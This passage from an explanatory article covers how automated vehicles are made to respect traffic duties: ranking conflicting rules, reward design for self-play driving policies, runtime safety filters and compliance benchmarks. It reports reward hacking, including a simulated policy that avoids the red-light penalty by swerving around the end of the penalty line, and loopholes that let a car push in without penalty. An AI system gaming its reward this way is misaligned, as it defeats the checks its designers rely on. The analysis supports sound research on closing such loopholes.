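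| Own delay | 600 s | 25 s | 82 s |

With danger ranked first every time, three orders of the remaining rules give three different results:

| Order after danger | Choice |
|---|---|
| Arrow, solid line, others' delay, own delay | Wait |
| Arrow, others' delay, solid line, own delay | Drive on |
| Own delay, others' delay, arrow, solid line | Turn from the next lane |

Under the first order, the car can't turn because of the arrow or drive on because of the solid line, so it sits there for ten minutes while 40 vehicles squeeze past. Ranking others' delay above the solid line is enough to get it moving. The third order ranks the passenger's time above every marking, which would be hard to defend to a regulator.

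If the engineer does not specify whether crossing the solid line is worse than delaying others, the rulebook rules out the turn but does not determine whether the vehicle should wait or drive on.

With weights, the choice depends on the length of the detour. Suppose disobeying the arrow adds 50 penalty points, crossing the solid line 20, each second of delay to others 0.1 and each second of delay to the car itself 0.5. Driving on totals 63 points, the turn 90.5 and waiting 340, so the car drives on. If the detour took a little over two minutes instead of 72 seconds, the turn against the arrow would have the lowest total. Under the second strict order, the car would drive on even if the detour took an hour. Most passengers would object, though they could understand the reason.

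The zeros in the first row also need checking, because the lorry stands to the left of the next lane and may hide oncoming traffic. If it does, turning left is dangerous and is rejected under all three orders.

### When someone else fails to give way

Priority never entitles drivers to cause a collision they could avoid. Section 11(3) of the StVO requires drivers with priority to give it up if the traffic situation demands it.

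The planner has to respond early when another driver fails to yield. Suppose the automated car is on a roundabout at 30 kilometres per hour when another driver pulls out and stalls in its path, 18 metres ahead. If the car starts braking after half a second, it must decelerate at 2.5 metres per second squared to stop in time. If it holds its speed for one more second because the other driver should have waited, it must decelerate at 6.3 metres per second squared, which is emergency braking.

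Braking for everyone who might fail to yield would also be a mistake. The car would brake at every side road, and drivers who noticed would learn to pull out in front of it. German courts generally let drivers trust others to obey the rules unless there are signs that they won't. An engineer can turn such a sign into a calculation, using the braking that the other car needs to stop at its line:

```
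required braking = speed² / (2 × distance to the line)
```

A car approaching a yield line at 40 kilometres per hour must brake at 2.1 metres per second squared to stop from 30 metres away, which is ordinary braking. From 15 metres, it must brake at 4.1 metres per second squared. If the other car is still travelling at 40 kilometres per hour at that distance, the automated car should assume that the other car may not stop, and start slowing down.

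Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) makes this attitude part of a formal model. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye published it in 2017, and Mehdipour and colleagues call it influential. One rule is that right of way is given, not taken. A green light or a priority sign means that others should let the car through, but if someone doesn't, the car must still respond. Another rule is that a car must avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another. RSS also defines how a driver must brake once the safety distance mentioned earlier for roundabout entries is lost, and it uses both the distance and the braking rule to assign blame for a crash.

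Critics object that RSS has no basis in national law. It formalizes common-sense driving and a general duty of care rather than any country's traffic code. Mehdipour and colleagues list other teams that derived formal rules about liability from the *Convention on Road Traffic*.

The objection is weak against the slogan, because section 11(3) of the StVO and the Highway Code both contain much the same idea. It is much stronger against the reaction times and braking rates that a manufacturer picked for its RSS distance, which a court has no reason to accept. A car could keep its RSS distance and still "substantially" hinder a driver with priority, which section 8 of the StVO forbids. RSS is therefore useful as a safety check in addition to the traffic rules, but it cannot replace them.

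### Whether a machine should ever break a rule

One argument against ever letting a machine break a traffic rule is that a manufacturer that programs cars to cross a solid line makes that decision for thousands of cars, while a human driver makes it only for one. No legislature has given manufacturers that power. A car that wrongly detects a blocked lane will also break the law needlessly, and Waymo's closed-lane incidents show that automated cars still misjudge unusual road layouts.

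On the other hand, Manas and colleagues note that in real driving a vehicle often cannot satisfy every rule at once. In the lorry example, a car that refuses to cross the line still commits a breach by obstructing traffic. Human drivers usually resolve such conflicts in seconds, and a fleet that cannot do so may block a street for everyone, including ambulances.

Exceptions in the law settle part of this dispute. Under Rule 129 of the Highway Code, drivers may cross a solid white centre line if necessary, provided the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a cyclist, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 miles per hour or less. Oregon has a similar exception for obstructions. A car that uses one of these exceptions breaks no rule, but its program has to define the terms carefully. If "stationary vehicle" includes cars waiting at a red light, the automated car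 could overtake the whole queue on the wrong side of the road.

Manas and Paschke start with a formula that requires a car at a red light to stop before the line, then add an exception that lets the car cross the line if a priority vehicle, such as an ambulance, is behind it. As written, the exception would also let the car drive straight through the junction into cross traffic, so it needs a limit on how far the car may move and a check that the way is clear.

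Its legal basis is also weak. Manas and Paschke cite the treaty's article on priority vehicles and section 35 of the StVO, but section 35 exempts the emergency vehicle itself. Other drivers' duty to clear the way comes from section 38, which doesn't mention red lights. Under Rule 219 of the Highway Code, drivers should let emergency vehicles pass while still complying with all traffic signs, so a car following the Manas and Paschke rule would go against British advice.

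In some cases the law contains no exception and no one is in danger, so the only reason to break the rule is to avoid delay. Under section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, a driverless vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a state of minimal risk, which usually means stopping safely. The vehicle then proposes a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it.

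This leaves the decision to break a rule to a person, but it works only if that person answers quickly and correctly. In the lorry example, the waiting car delays other drivers by about 40 seconds in total for each minute it waits, so an answer within a minute does little harm. If a power cut stops 50 cars at once and each supervisor handles them one by one, the last cars may wait longer than they would have waited for the tow truck.

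## Training a learned policy to respect the duties

Engineers can code a ranked list of duties into a hand-written planner, but a learned policy has no such list, so its developers have to teach it the duties or enforce them from outside the policy. They can train it on recordings of human drivers, reward it for lawful driving in simulation, correct it afterwards with examples of lawful driving, or check its commands while the car drives. Many projects combine several of these methods.

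### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning does not require developers to define giving way. They train the network on recorded scenes by having it predict what the driver did next and adjusting it until its predictions match the recording. If the recorded drivers usually yield, the network should learn to yield too.

A policy trained to imitate human drivers also learns their bad habits. A perfect copy of the drivers Belz filmed would exit about half of its roundabouts without signaling. Developers can delete the bad examples, but they need a rule checker to find them, and its thresholds are uncertain.

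Recordings also contain few conflicts. Most cars reach a junction when no other road user is close enough to matter, so a network can match nearly all the data without learning how to handle a conflict. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that takes in camera images and text to copy a scripted driver in the CARLA simulator. The model passed 92.9 per cent of their traffic-rule checks, but it did not start slowing down in any test image where the rules required it to give way to a pedestrian. The scripted driver reacted to red lights and to obstacles ahead, so its drives may have contained few examples of yielding.

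Small errors also add up, because an imitation policy that drifts from what the human driver would have done faces scenes its training data barely covers, and its next prediction is worse. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested an imitation policy trained on 52 days of recorded driving. It collided in 4.4 per cent of test scenes when the other road users replayed recorded human drives, and in 6.1 per cent when copies of the policy drove every car. With only 30 minutes of recordings, it collided in 17.9 and 9.5 per cent of scenes respectively.

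### Gigaflow and learning from reward

Self-play avoids the shortage of recordings, because the simulator can produce as many conflicts as the developers want. The best-known example is Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). One network controls up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on each map, each with a random destination. The network trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any human driving data and beat the best earlier results on three driving benchmarks.

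Its reward has nine terms, which cover reaching goals, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, speed, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, and a small penalty for each moment spent moving. The simulator varies most of the weights from car to car and gives the network the weights of the car it is driving. The same network can therefore drive cautiously or aggressively, depending on the weights.

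In a long simulated test with settings that favored safety, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents, defined as collisions or leaving the road. A car that pushed in at every yield line without causing a crash would have the same record, and none of the nine terms covers giving way.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also had to keep red lights to ten seconds or less, because training gives more weight to rewards that arrive sooner. Suppose a reward loses 2 per cent of its value for every second of delay, reaching the destination earns 1 point, and the penalty for running the light is 0.5. Running the light leaves 0.5 points. Waiting ten seconds leaves 0.82, so the car waits. Waiting a minute leaves 0.30, so it runs the light. With these figures, the car runs any light that would hold it for more than 34 seconds.

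The team reports that the trained policy also waits at much longer lights, because it reacts only to the present scene and doesn't track how long it has waited. A yield line on a busy roundabout poses the same problem, but the developers can't shorten the wait there because it depends on the traffic.

Later projects have extended the method. *TerraZero* (2026) trains without human demonstrations on real maps from four cities, and *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own rewards and ways of moving. PlusAI (2026), a company developing self-driving software, says that yielding to merging vehicles emerges in its self-play training without anyone programming it. The University of Tartu study by Sisask and colleagues tested whether such yielding follows the law.

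### The Tartu experiment

The team trained its policies on the map of Tartu because it wants to deploy them there. Each training episode covers 200 by 200 metres and lasts 20 to 40 seconds. The simulator places 32 vehicles, from bicycle-sized to bus-sized, along with up to 48 more stationary vehicles and pedestrians who cross on fixed paths. It turns all traffic lights off in half the episodes and changes them at random in the rest. Each moving vehicle follows up to eight waypoints generated from the lane graph.

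| Event | Reward or penalty |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 |
| Hitting another vehicle | −C × (1 + 0.1 × speed in m/s), with C between 0 and 1 |
| Hitting the road edge | The same formula, with its own C |
| Crossing a traffic-light line on red | Between 0 and −1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering harder than 3 m/s² | Up to −0.01 per tenth of a second |
| Driving near the lane centre and in the lane's direction | Small rewards, with penalties for straying |
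| Moving at 2.5 m/s or more | Up to +0.00025 per tenth of a second |
| Crossing a yield or stop line | Nothing |
| Driving past a waiting pedestrian | Nothing |

With C at its maximum, the penalty for a collision at 36 km/h is 2 points, equal to the reward for eight waypoints. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to avoid crashes but no direct incentive to respect priority.

The team then tested the better-performing of its two networks in scenes built on the same map. In 128 scenes the car had to turn but started in the wrong lane, and it turned from the correct lane in 127 of them. The route probably helped, because its waypoints follow lanes from which the turn is legal and the car has to pass within a few metres of each one.

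In about 90 per cent of right turns, the car moved over almost immediately, but for left turns it changed lanes only one to three seconds before turning. The study doesn't explain the difference. At 50 km/h, one to three seconds is 14 to 42 metres from the turn, and on many streets the solid line has already started by then. The policy's inputs include lane centrelines and road edges but no solid lines. The policy is also given only its next two waypoints, which cover about ten seconds of driving, or roughly 140 metres at 50 km/h. Changing two lanes in dense traffic can take 500 metres or more.

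For the priority tests, the team built 63 scenes in which one car on a main road and another on a side road approached an intersection or roundabout. Only the side road had a yield line, and the cars would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. The cars never collided, but in 59 per cent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited.

The team then repeated the tests with the yield lines hidden from the policy. The outcome changed in only one scene, where the car on the side road now gave way, as the law requires. So the tests provide no evidence that the policy uses the lines.

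The policy was also inconsistent at pedestrian crossings. It stopped in 39 per cent of 64 scenes with a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14 per cent, drove behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent and drove in front in 15 per cent. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and driving behind as yielding, though a pedestrian might not if the car passes close behind.

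### Safe driving without legal priority

Two cars can avoid each other without taking legal priority into account, as long as both follow the same convention for who goes first. Self-play teaches such a convention because every car runs a copy of the same policy. If the policy learns a convention such as "the car that would arrive first goes first", the cars rarely crash, and the reward does not favour the legal rule over this one.

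The main-road car gave way in 59 per cent of the scenes, but some of those entries may have been legal. The law lets an entering driver slow others gently, and the study doesn't report how hard the main-road cars braked. None of the 63 scenes ended in a crash, but that is too few scenes to show that crashes are very rare. A policy that crashed in nearly 5 per cent of such scenes would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through all 63 without a crash.

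The habit becomes dangerous when the other driver is human. Suppose an automated car pulls out of a side road 30 metres in front of a human driver doing 50 km/h. Another copy of the policy would expect this and brake at once, at about 3.2 metres per second squared. The human driver expects the car to stay behind its line and takes 1.5 seconds to react, which leaves 9 metres. Stopping in that distance takes more than 10 metres per second squared, which is more than most tyres can deliver.

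The study's tests in CARLA, where scripted programs drive the other cars, support the same conclusion. The team watched 117 stop-sign violations by its policy. In 62 per cent there was nobody to yield to, in 24 per cent the car yielded but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14 per cent it drove on and created a dangerous situation. Two of the policy's 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it did not yield at a four-way stop.

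Gigaflow had almost no stop-sign violations on the same benchmarks. A difference in the reward may be one reason. The main text of the Gigaflow paper mentions penalties for running red lights "or stop signs", but the detailed list in its appendix includes red lights and not stop signs. Sisask and colleagues noticed the conflict but could not tell which version was right.

### A loophole at red lights

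Reward hacking means earning a reward, or avoiding a penalty, in a way the designer did not intend. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a common example, in which a simulated car drives in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly.

The Tartu policy sometimes ran red lights without a penalty. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and it penalises a car that touches the line. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy avoided the penalty by moving into that lane, driving around the end of the line and continuing through the junction.

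Sisask and colleagues checked 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16 per cent to this trick. Most of the others arose because the two simulators define a violation differently. The Tartu simulator penalises a car only for touching the line on red, while CARLA also penalises a car that crossed the line legally but had not fully entered the junction when the light turned red.

The team suggests adding a penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red. That would close the loophole, but it could penalise a car that entered on green and is still clearing the junction. To avoid this, the simulator would need to record the colour of the light when the car entered, wherever it crossed into the junction. Checking the formal rules for traffic lights requires the same record.

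### Designing a reward for giving way

A reward for giving way is harder to write. Sisask and colleagues say they have not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car yielded at a line. The legal test depends on what the other driver had to do because of the entering car, but recorded positions don't show whether a driver in the roundabout slowed for that car or to exit. The German "not endanger" wording has the same problem.

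A small example shows the problem. A car at a roundabout earns 1 point for reaching its exit and loses 0.02 points for each second of delay. It can enter now or wait eight seconds for a larger gap. One reward design deducts 0.5 points for crossing the yield line. Another deducts points when a car already in the roundabout has to brake harder than 1 m/s², at 0.2 points for each m/s² above that. The table gives the totals.

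| Situation | Penalty for crossing the line: enter now | Wait 8 s | Penalty for forcing braking: enter now | Wait 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring empty | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| A car on the ring would have to brake at 3 m/s² | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The car has to cross the line on every trip, so the penalty for crossing it gives the same totals in both situations, and the policy enters at once, whoever is coming. If the penalty is raised to 2 points, the car never enters, because driving through then earns −1, while standing at the line for the whole 40-second episode earns −0.8.

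With the penalty for forced braking, the car enters an empty ring immediately but waits when another car is approaching. This follows the advice in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) to reward outcomes instead of particular ways of achieving them.

But the braking penalty also has a loophole, because it misses gentle braking. A car on the ring that brakes at 1 metre per second squared for five seconds slows from 30 to 12 km/h, and the entering car gets no penalty. A policy can exploit this by approaching the line fast enough that cars on the ring slow down, and early enough that they do so gently. In self-play, the cars on the ring run the same policy and learn to slow down early to avoid crashes, so the entering car can push in without a penalty. The result would look much like the Tartu tests, with no collisions but priority often reversed.

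The designer can close this loophole in at least two ways. One is to have the simulator return to the moment before the entry and rerun the scene with the entering car held behind its line. The difference in the other car's speed between the two runs is the effect of the entry. A car that was slowing for its exit slows in both runs, so that slowing isn't counted. This method needs extra simulation. The other way is to add some cars that hold their speed wherever they have priority, so that pushing in leads to collisions. Gigaflow similarly encourages general caution by including a few cars that sometimes brake without warning or cannot see others.

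Other teams reward yielding, or penalise failing to yield, more directly. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025), a car loses 30 points for entering a zebra crossing without yielding to a nearby pedestrian, and half a point for each unit of time before it gets across. The penalty for not yielding therefore equals the penalty for waiting 60 units of time. If pedestrians keep coming for longer than that, the car scores higher by driving through.

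*MTA-RL* (2026) rewards a car for being almost stationary within two metres of a place where it has to stop. The car could collect this reward for as long as the duty lasts, so its weight must stay small compared with the reward for progress. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that penalties based on fixed distances did not teach a car to stop reliably at red lights and crossings. The team instead used a virtual leader, an imaginary vehicle ahead of the car, so that the car could stop by using its skill at following other cars. They also made the penalty for an unnecessary stop as large as the reward for a correct one, because otherwise the car might learn to stop everywhere.

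### Adding a little human driving

Recordings of human driving can steer self-play towards the habits that other drivers expect. Cornelisse and colleagues first train a small imitation model, called an anchor, on a few recordings. They then run self-play with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They also add a penalty that grows as the policy's choices move away from what the anchor would do in the same scene.

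In tests among replayed human drives, adding 30 minutes of human driving data cut the share of scenes in which the policy caused a collision from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent. Three hours of data cut it to 0.6 per cent. The crashes were also less severe. Without human data, 23.3 per cent of them involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour (24 km/h), compared with 2.0 per cent for a policy with human data. However, the rate of leaving the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent with 30 minutes of data.

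These tests check priority better than self-play does, because the replayed cars never slow down for the policy, so it crashes if it pushes in front of them. The videos show the policy yielding more at intersections, though Cornelisse and colleagues did not count how often this happened. On the 200 hardest scenes, the policies with human data still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent.

Half an hour of driving is only about 200 scenes of nine seconds. Some will show a driver yielding at a junction, but none may show a bus leaving its stop or a two-lane roundabout. The recordings also reflect the traffic rules of the place where they were made. The anchor data came from the United States, so a team in Tartu or London would need its own recordings. *SPACeR* (2025) instead anchors self-play to a large model of human driving, which covers more situations but needs far more recordings.

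### Correcting a trained policy

Developers can also take a policy that already drives well and train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. This works best when the faults are few and someone can reliably pick the good examples. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the method on a policy that, rather than pushing in, hesitated until time ran out in 23.1 per cent of interactive tests. Telling the policy to drive more aggressively raised its score, but also raised the share of tests in which it caused a collision from 3.75 to 4.38 per cent.

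CounterPlay instead returns to a moment before the failure and reruns the policy in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. If a retry succeeds twice, the policy learns to copy it while driving in its normal style. This fixed 45.9 per cent of the timeouts, compared with 4.9 per cent for the same amount of ordinary training. Collisions that the policy caused fell to 2.57 per cent.

The rule for choosing which retries the policy copies matters as much as the training method. CounterPlay rejects a retry if it causes another vehicle to crash or leave the road, or to do so earlier. It still accepts a retry that makes a car with priority brake hard. A developer who cares about priority would have to add a yield check, such as the comparison of two simulated runs, before the policy copies any retries.

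Dagda and colleagues added three such checks for part of the Highway Code, written in first-order logic, which combines true-or-false statements about objects. The speed check (Rule 125) takes the lowest of four limits, set by the road layout, other road users, the weather and visibility. The distance check (Rule 126) multiplies a basic stopping distance by the largest of several risk factors. The priority check (based on Rules H1 and H2) covers pedestrians and cyclists at certain crossings, and pedestrians at junctions where the car is turning.

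A separate vision-language model reads each camera image and reports facts such as "a pedestrian is waiting to cross". The policy proposes four possible actions, a simple model of vehicle motion projects each one a short way ahead, and the checker scores the results. A rule scores +1 if the action satisfies it and −1 if it does not. A rule that does not apply is left out of the average. The reward for each action is:

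```
R = average score of the rules that apply
    + 0.05 × share of those rules satisfied
    − squared difference from the scripted driver's action
```

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting, only the priority rule applies, and the scripted driver kept the throttle at 0.5. Copying the driver scores −1. Releasing the throttle, which starts to slow the vehicle, scores 1 + 0.05 − 0.25 = 0.80. Slowing down therefore scores higher even though the driver set a bad example, a result plain imitation could not achieve.

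After this training, the best version passed 97.6 per cent of the checks, up from 92.9, and passed the priority check in every test image where it applied. Its score for following distance barely improved, from 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1.

When Dagda and colleagues left the priority rule out of the reward, the violation rate for that rule rose from 0 to 6.1 per cent. The rate also rose when they kept the priority rule but removed another, to 5.4 per cent without the speed rule and 4.4 per cent without the distance rule. These results do not fit their claim that each rule mainly teaches its own behaviour.

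The averaging also gives all three rules equal weight, so when all three apply, failing to give way to a pedestrian reduces the reward as much as following slightly too closely. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises adding several aims into a single number because it hides the trade-offs between them.

The priority check also tests only whether the car starts to slow down. A car can pass it in one image by braking lightly, then drive over the crossing a second later without yielding to the pedestrian. The trained policy did brake more often while driving straight, in 38.7 per cent of cases compared with about 30 per cent for two other versions of the same training.

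In the offline evaluation, the policy predicted its next five actions for each of about 3,600 stored images. It never drove, so it is unknown whether its errors would build up or whether it would move off again after yielding. The same kind of checker supplied both the reward and the test score. If the vision-language model misses a pedestrian, the rule does not apply and the policy receives no penalty. The rules do not cover roundabouts, lane choice or buses, and the priority check leaves out giving way to other cars.

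### Checking the policy while it drives

Training can make violations rare but can't rule them out. Many developers therefore add a program that checks each command before the car carries it out. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes several designs. A shield rejects or replaces an unsafe command, a safety filter changes it as little as possible, and run-time assurance hands control to a trusted backup. Each design needs a condition for stepping in and a safe action to take instead.

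At a yield line, the filter can use the formal entry rule. If the policy commands throttle when a car on the ring is too close, the filter holds the automated vehicle behind the line. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) checks commands against traffic rules and for possible contact with other objects, and it can override the policy by braking. It also keeps a record of its duties at signals and stop signs over time, so it does not release the vehicle as soon as the reason for stopping disappears from view.

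Every intervention has a drawback, and the simplest is delay. In the earlier example of a roundabout with traffic at 30 km/h, a car rolling up to the line needed a gap of 3.7 seconds, while a car starting from rest needed 6.0. A strict filter that stops the rolling car therefore makes it need a longer gap. With 900 vehicles an hour spaced at random, the next one is at least 3.7 seconds away 40 per cent of the time, but at least 6.0 seconds away only 22 per cent of the time.

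The filter can also interrupt a manoeuvre when stopping is dangerous. Suppose the car enters lawfully and a driver on the ring then speeds up. The car no longer satisfies the entry rule, and a filter that responds by braking leaves it standing across the ring. The filter therefore has to decide before the car commits to entering, and afterwards help it clear the ring. Braking is also the wrong response 25 metres behind a bus that has just signalled, as in the earlier example.

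A policy trained without the filter may also behave badly after an intervention. Because nothing overrode its commands in training, it may keep commanding throttle while the filter blocks it, which passengers feel as jerks. Most filters make this worse by switching fully on or off, as *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out. Intervening earlier can help. In an example in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a shield reacted to a collision risk sooner than a standard emergency brake and slowed the car more gently.

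The filter also replaces the policy's judgement with the rules its engineers wrote. If they forgot the exception for police officers, the filter stops a car that is correctly obeying an officer's signal to go through a red light. This is a reason to limit the filter to duties whose exceptions the engineers have covered, and to let the policy choose among lawful actions.

Developers should report how often the filter steps in, as well as how safely the whole car drives. A car that commits no violations but needs a veto at every second roundabout has a policy that hasn't learned to yield. The vetoed scenes are useful for the policy's next round of training. *EvoPlan* (2026) lists the number of vetoes beside the driving score and the number of completed routes. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which tests a filter for cruise control,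 also measures jerk and how far the filter changed each action. That filter took less than two milliseconds per step on the test computer, so it added little computing time.

A filter also fails along with the policy if both rely on the same faulty camera or map, as *Towards Safe World Models* warns. The training treated every line on the Tartu map as a yield line, so the policy lets the car roll past a stop sign. A filter that treated the lines the same way would not prevent this.

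## Testing whether the system obeys, and who answers when it does not

The most common error in testing a yield rule is to test it where there is nobody to yield to. A car on an empty road trivially satisfies the rule, just as most vehicles in the German recordings satisfied the stop rule without ever facing a stop sign.

Suppose a faulty program enters every roundabout without checking for traffic. It breaks the rule whenever a circulating vehicle is less than 6.0 seconds away, the gap that a car starting from rest needed in the earlier example. If circulating vehicles are spaced at random, the program complies at about 90 per cent of its entries when 60 vehicles an hour are circulating, and at 22 per cent when there are 900.

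A tester has to create a conflict in which the vehicle must yield, and count only the runs in which that conflict occurred. Two dummy programs can show whether a test scene works. The first never gives way, and the rule checker should report a violation. The second never moves, which satisfies every yield rule, so the test also needs a requirement that this program fails, such as reaching the exit within a minute of the road becoming clear.

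### How many clean runs are enough

A car that fails in 3 per cent of conflicts has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 of them without a failure (0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times). After 100 clean runs, a tester can therefore rule out failure rates above about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but a true rate just below 3 per cent remains possible. For n clean runs:

```
highest failure rate still possible = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3/n
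```

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 100 runs raises the limit to 4.7 per cent, and getting back to 3 per cent takes nearly 160 runs with only one failure. If the developers fix the fault, they need new scenes for the next count, because the software may now pass the old ones for reasons that don't apply to other scenes.

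On a test track where each run takes three minutes, 3,000 runs take 150 hours and cover only one kind of conflict. Simulation is much faster, but the formula holds only if the runs are independent. Ten runs at one junction with slightly different traffic may all succeed or fail for the same reason, such as how the planner handles a bend.

### Obeying the sign and arriving

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far built around creating the conflict. It adds 34 traffic signs to the MetaDrive driving simulator, each with a program that detects violations. The rules come from the Russian traffic code. The share of signs with an equivalent in the six other countries checked ranges from 84 per cent in France to 100 per cent in Turkey.

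The 29 scenario types are based on the signs and fall into four groups: priority, speed limits, obstacles and routing. The maps are 26,020 sections of real Moscow streets. Each scenario type uses 100 of these maps, 20 of them reserved for testing, and each map has ten variants with different traffic, speeds and starting lanes. This gives 200 test scenes for each type, or 5,800 in total.

To test yielding, the simulator holds back a line of cars on the main road and releases it as the tested car approaches. At crossings, pedestrians step out at set times, including some who arrive late. In the routing scenes, the car must take a longer route to its destination to obey the rule, because taking the shortest one would break it.

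A run succeeds only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination, so neither of the two dummy programs could score well on the yielding scenes.

| Planner | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight standard planners | 2.0–18.6% | 10.2–34.6% | 0.7–3.7% | 0.0–1.1% | 2.9–9.0% |
| Fine-tuned planner | 57.2% | 96.2% | 90.8% | 58.4% | 72.3% |
| Best planner with the rules programmed in | 80.6% | 95.2% | 87.9% | 68.5% | 80.0% |

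The standard planners had no information about the signs, so they could not be expected to obey them. Their scores show that ordinary good driving does not by itself produce compliance. One of them, CaRL, reached its destination in 73.7 per cent of scenes but scored 2.9 per cent overall. The fine-tuned planner, which had trained on drives by planners with the rules programmed in, reached its destination in 74.8 per cent of scenes and scored 72.3 per cent overall.

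The usual driving score, which combines progress with penalties for mistakes, was also a poor indicator of compliance. Across nine planners, the rankings by driving score and by the new measure had a slight negative correlation (−0.20). Collision rates correlated much more strongly with the new measure (−0.93), except in the routing scenes.

The fine-tuned planner still performed worst on the priority group. It complied in about 81 per cent of roundabout scenes and the same share of pedestrian-crossing scenes, or roughly 38 violations in each set of 200. Those two scenario types produced 36.4 per cent of all its violations.

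Smirnova and colleagues also report that the planner obeyed the sign in 96.6 per cent of all scenes, but this figure includes 1,430 of the 5,800 scenes (24.7 per cent) in which the car broke no sign rule but never reached its destination. Some of those cars crashed or left the road before the rule had been fully tested, much as a yield rule goes untested on an empty road. The planner obeyed the sign and reached its destination in 71.9 per cent of scenes and broke the rule in 3.4 per cent. In many of the remaining scenes, it is uncertain whether the planner would have obeyed.

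### Hiding the sign

A planner can also comply with a sign without responding to it, for example by slowing at every junction. To check for this, Smirnova and colleagues ran the fine-tuned planner twice on one variant of each test map, 580 scenes in all. In the second run, they kept each sign as an object but withheld its type from the planner.

Without the signs, the score fell from 72.8 to 15.4 per cent, and compliance in the priority scenes fell from 71.4 to 18.5 per cent. The planner's behaviour therefore depends on the signs, unlike that of the Tartu policy, which hardly changed when its testers hid the yield lines. At pedestrian crossings, however, the planner complied in all 20 scenes with or without the sign. Smirnova and colleagues attribute this to the road markings and visible pedestrians.

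The compliance figures from this smaller test don't fit those from the full one. If the 71.4 per cent rate in the priority scenes held in the full test, its 1,200 priority scenes would have produced about 340 violations, but it recorded only 198 violations of any kind. The paper does not explain the difference. The large fall after hiding the signs is still convincing, but the exact compliance rates are less certain than the scores that also require the vehicle to arrive.

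Smirnova and colleagues state three limits of the benchmark. It covers only rules attached to signs, so it omits default rules such as right before left. The planner receives each sign as data, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the system can see or read signs. Each scene tests one main rule, although other traffic may complicate it. Of the three duties, the benchmark covers roundabout entry. It has scenes about keeping out of bus lanes, but none in which a bus leaves its stop.

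### Several rules at once

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveCombo*, study the third of those limits. They wrote about 70,000 multiple-choice questions from the driving manuals and traffic codes of five countries, and illustrated them with frames from the CARLA simulator. The questions have five levels. Level 1 tests a single rule, levels 2 to 4 combine compatible rules, and level 5 combines a rule that requires an action with one that forbids it.

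The test covered 14 models that take in both images and text. OpenAI's GPT-5 pro, the best on most levels, answered 86.9 per cent of the level 1 questions correctly, about 70 per cent at level 4 and 44.2 per cent at level 5. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent. Thirty human drivers answered a sample from every level and got more than 98 per cent right. The models' accuracy also fell by over 20 percentage points when a scene contained four or five rules instead of two.

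Poor vision explains little of the models' failure at level 5. When a written description replaced the images, the best score rose only to 47.4 per cent. Training on the benchmark's own questions helped more, and the best retrained model reached 60.2 per cent. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do considerably better.

The answers at level 5 also depend on which rule the question writers ranked higher. Ma and colleagues cite two Chinese statutes for their priority principles, though the questions come from five countries. A model could therefore lose points for correctly applying another country's ranking.

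A multiple-choice test cannot show how a car would drive. The test lists the lawful action among four options, while a planner has to find that action and carry it out in time. "Let the bus pull out" may be the right answer, but it doesn't specify whether to brake at 1.5 or 5.3 metres per second squared. A car can also obey rules that its language model gets wrong, if a separate program enforces them.

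Ma and colleagues found that training another model on the questions brought its planned paths closer to those of human drivers, reducing the average error from 3.06 to 2.53 metres. But the drives used for comparison were ordinary recordings, and a path close to a human driver's is not necessarily lawful.

### A test for each duty

| Duty | Conflict to create | What to measure | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
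| Lane before a turn | The car starts two lanes from its turn lane, 300 m before the solid line, in moving traffic | Where it crosses each line; braking by the vehicle behind it in the new lane | It crosses no solid line, turns only from a permitted lane and forces nobody to brake above the limit |
| Roundabout entry | The car waits at the line with a circulating car 3, 5.4 or 8 seconds away | Braking by the circulating car; time spent waiting | It waits at 3 seconds and goes at 8; at 5.4 it may do either, if the other car brakes only gently |
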